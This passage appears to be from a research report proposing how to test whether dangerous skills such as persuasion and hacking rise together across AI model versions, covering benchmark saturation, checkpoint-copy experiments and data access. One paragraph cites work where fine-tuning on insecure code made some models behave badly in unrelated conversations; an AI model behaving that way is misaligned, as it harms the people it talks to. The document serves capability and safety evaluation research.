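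A test's maximum score can hide the fact that two skills are improving together, by making one seem to stop improving. It can also make two unrelated skills seem to move together, if their scores level off at about the same time.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) uses "saturation" to mean that a test no longer reliably separates the best models, which can happen before they have mastered it. Small test sets reach that point sooner. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. Even among benchmarks under two years old, the rate was 43%, compared with 55% for those over five years old, a difference that could be due to chance. The private tasks therefore need a wide range of difficulty from the start. If later versions solve nearly all of them, the researchers should add harder tasks and test every earlier version on those too.

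Some conclusions survive even if we trust only the order of the scores:

- **Direction.** A new version is better or worse than its predecessor at a skill.
- **Breadth.** Every skill, or only some of them, improved between the first and last versions.
- **Experimental comparisons.** A copy with one kind of training is better or worse at a skill than a copy without it.

Loadings, trend removal, correlations between gains and statements such as "83% of the gain came from general training" all require a scale on which equal score differences represent equal differences in skill. Rank correlations are a poor replacement because two skills that rise with every release have a rank correlation of 1 whether or not their gains are related. But both readings of the lineage claim are about the direction of change, so ranks are enough to test the core of each.

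### Experiments on copies of one checkpoint

To find out why a skill rose, researchers can take one checkpoint and continue its training in several ways. Pu and colleagues recommend this design for systems that revise their own methods of improvement. They would start two copies from the same state, with the same tasks, permissions and budget, and vary only the method. In a review they cite, only four of the 26 studies that claimed to improve such a method compared the old and new versions from identical starting points with equal budgets.

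The most useful experiment for testing the lineage claim would train four copies of one starting checkpoint, two for a short time and two for a long time. Within each pair, one copy trains on material that teaches persuasion and the other on the same amount of unrelated text. Suppose the starting checkpoint scores 36 at persuasion and the copies finish as follows.

| Continuation | Persuasion material withheld | Persuasion material included |
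|---|---|---|
| Short | 40 | 50 |
| Long | 52 | 56 |

Longer training raises persuasion by 12 points even when the continuation includes no material meant to teach it, as the causal reading predicts. Adding that material raises the score by 10 points in the short run but only 4 in the long one, because the two kinds of training partly teach the same things. Comparing only the two long runs would therefore suggest that the material hardly matters. Moonshot's comparison of Kimi models also lacks short runs.

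The same design can test transfer. Researchers train one copy on coding exercises and another on an equal amount of unrelated text, then measure persuasion in both.

Withholding persuasion completely would be difficult, because the starting checkpoint has already learned from the adverts, speeches and ordinary arguments found throughout web text. A narrower skill, such as bargaining over a price or exploiting one type of software flaw, would be easier to remove. For a stricter test, researchers would have to filter the text before pretraining. They should also test each copy again after a brief course of persuasion training, in case the longer run only made the copy quicker to learn persuasion.

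The experiment has to start from several checkpoints. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned different checkpoints of one model on insecure code, which can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Some checkpoints became measurably worse behaved and others slightly safer, so the result of testing only one would have depended on which was chosen.

Each pair of copies counts as one observation, however many questions the copies answer. If the copies trained longer were 4 points more persuasive on average over five pairs, and the differences had a standard deviation of 3 points, the 95% interval would run from 0.3 to 7.7 points, so five pairs would be just enough to show the direction of an effect of that size.

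### What each result would imply

Releases test the descriptive reading and experiments test the causal one, so a result can settle one and leave the other open.

| Result | Descriptive reading | Causal reading |
|---|---|---|
| Every skill rises in nearly every lineage, including neglected ones | Supported | More plausible, but developers may have worked on those skills without saying so |
| Trained skills rise and neglected ones do not | False for the neglected skills | Doubtful for them, unless something in the recipe held them back |
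| Skills rise together, but gains are unrelated once the trend is gone | Supported | Open, because steady general progress and steady separate work both fit |
| Between-lineage and within-lineage loadings are equal and positive | Supported if general capability rises | Open, although tables of many models become a good guide to the next release |
| A skill's within-lineage loading is zero or negative | Doubtful for that skill | Open, because other changes may cancel a general improvement |
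| Longer training raises a withheld skill | Not tested | Supported for that skill and recipe |
| Longer training leaves a withheld skill unchanged in a large enough experiment | Not tested | False, or nearly so, for that skill and recipe |
| Longer training raises a withheld skill, but the skill falls from release to release | False for that skill | Supported, with some other change outweighing the improvement |

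A mixed answer is likely. The causal reading could be true for hacking but not persuasion, or for larger training runs but not new kinds of reinforcement learning. The study should therefore report results for each skill and type of improvement instead of averaging them.

### Who has the data

Developers have most of what the study needs, including the checkpoints, the training mixtures, the lists of post-training tasks and the candidate models they decided not to release. They also have the computing power to continue training a leading model in several ways. Anthropic already scores its models on hundreds of internal benchmarks, and Moonshot has trained at least one model with and without material aimed at a dangerous skill. A company could publish each version's score on each skill and a short description of what changed, without releasing its parameters or training text.

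Government evaluators also have part of the record. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, could repeat its hacking tests on new models and on old ones that developers still make available. But companies can withdraw old commercial models at any time, so evaluators would need an agreement to keep access, or they would have to rely on open-weight lineages such as Qwen and DeepSeek, whose old versions anyone can store.

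Some of the work could begin with public material. With the OLMo 3 and Apertus checkpoints and training data, researchers can see what each model learned from and continue its training. The Open LLM Leaderboard has answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 models, which would help estimate between-lineage loadings, though it doesn't test hacking or persuasion. An outside team could run the four-copy experiment on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and measure persuasion with a few thousand participants per copy. Hacking would be harder to study, because a model that small may fail nearly every realistic attack, and researchers couldn't tell from scores near zero whether the skill is rising.
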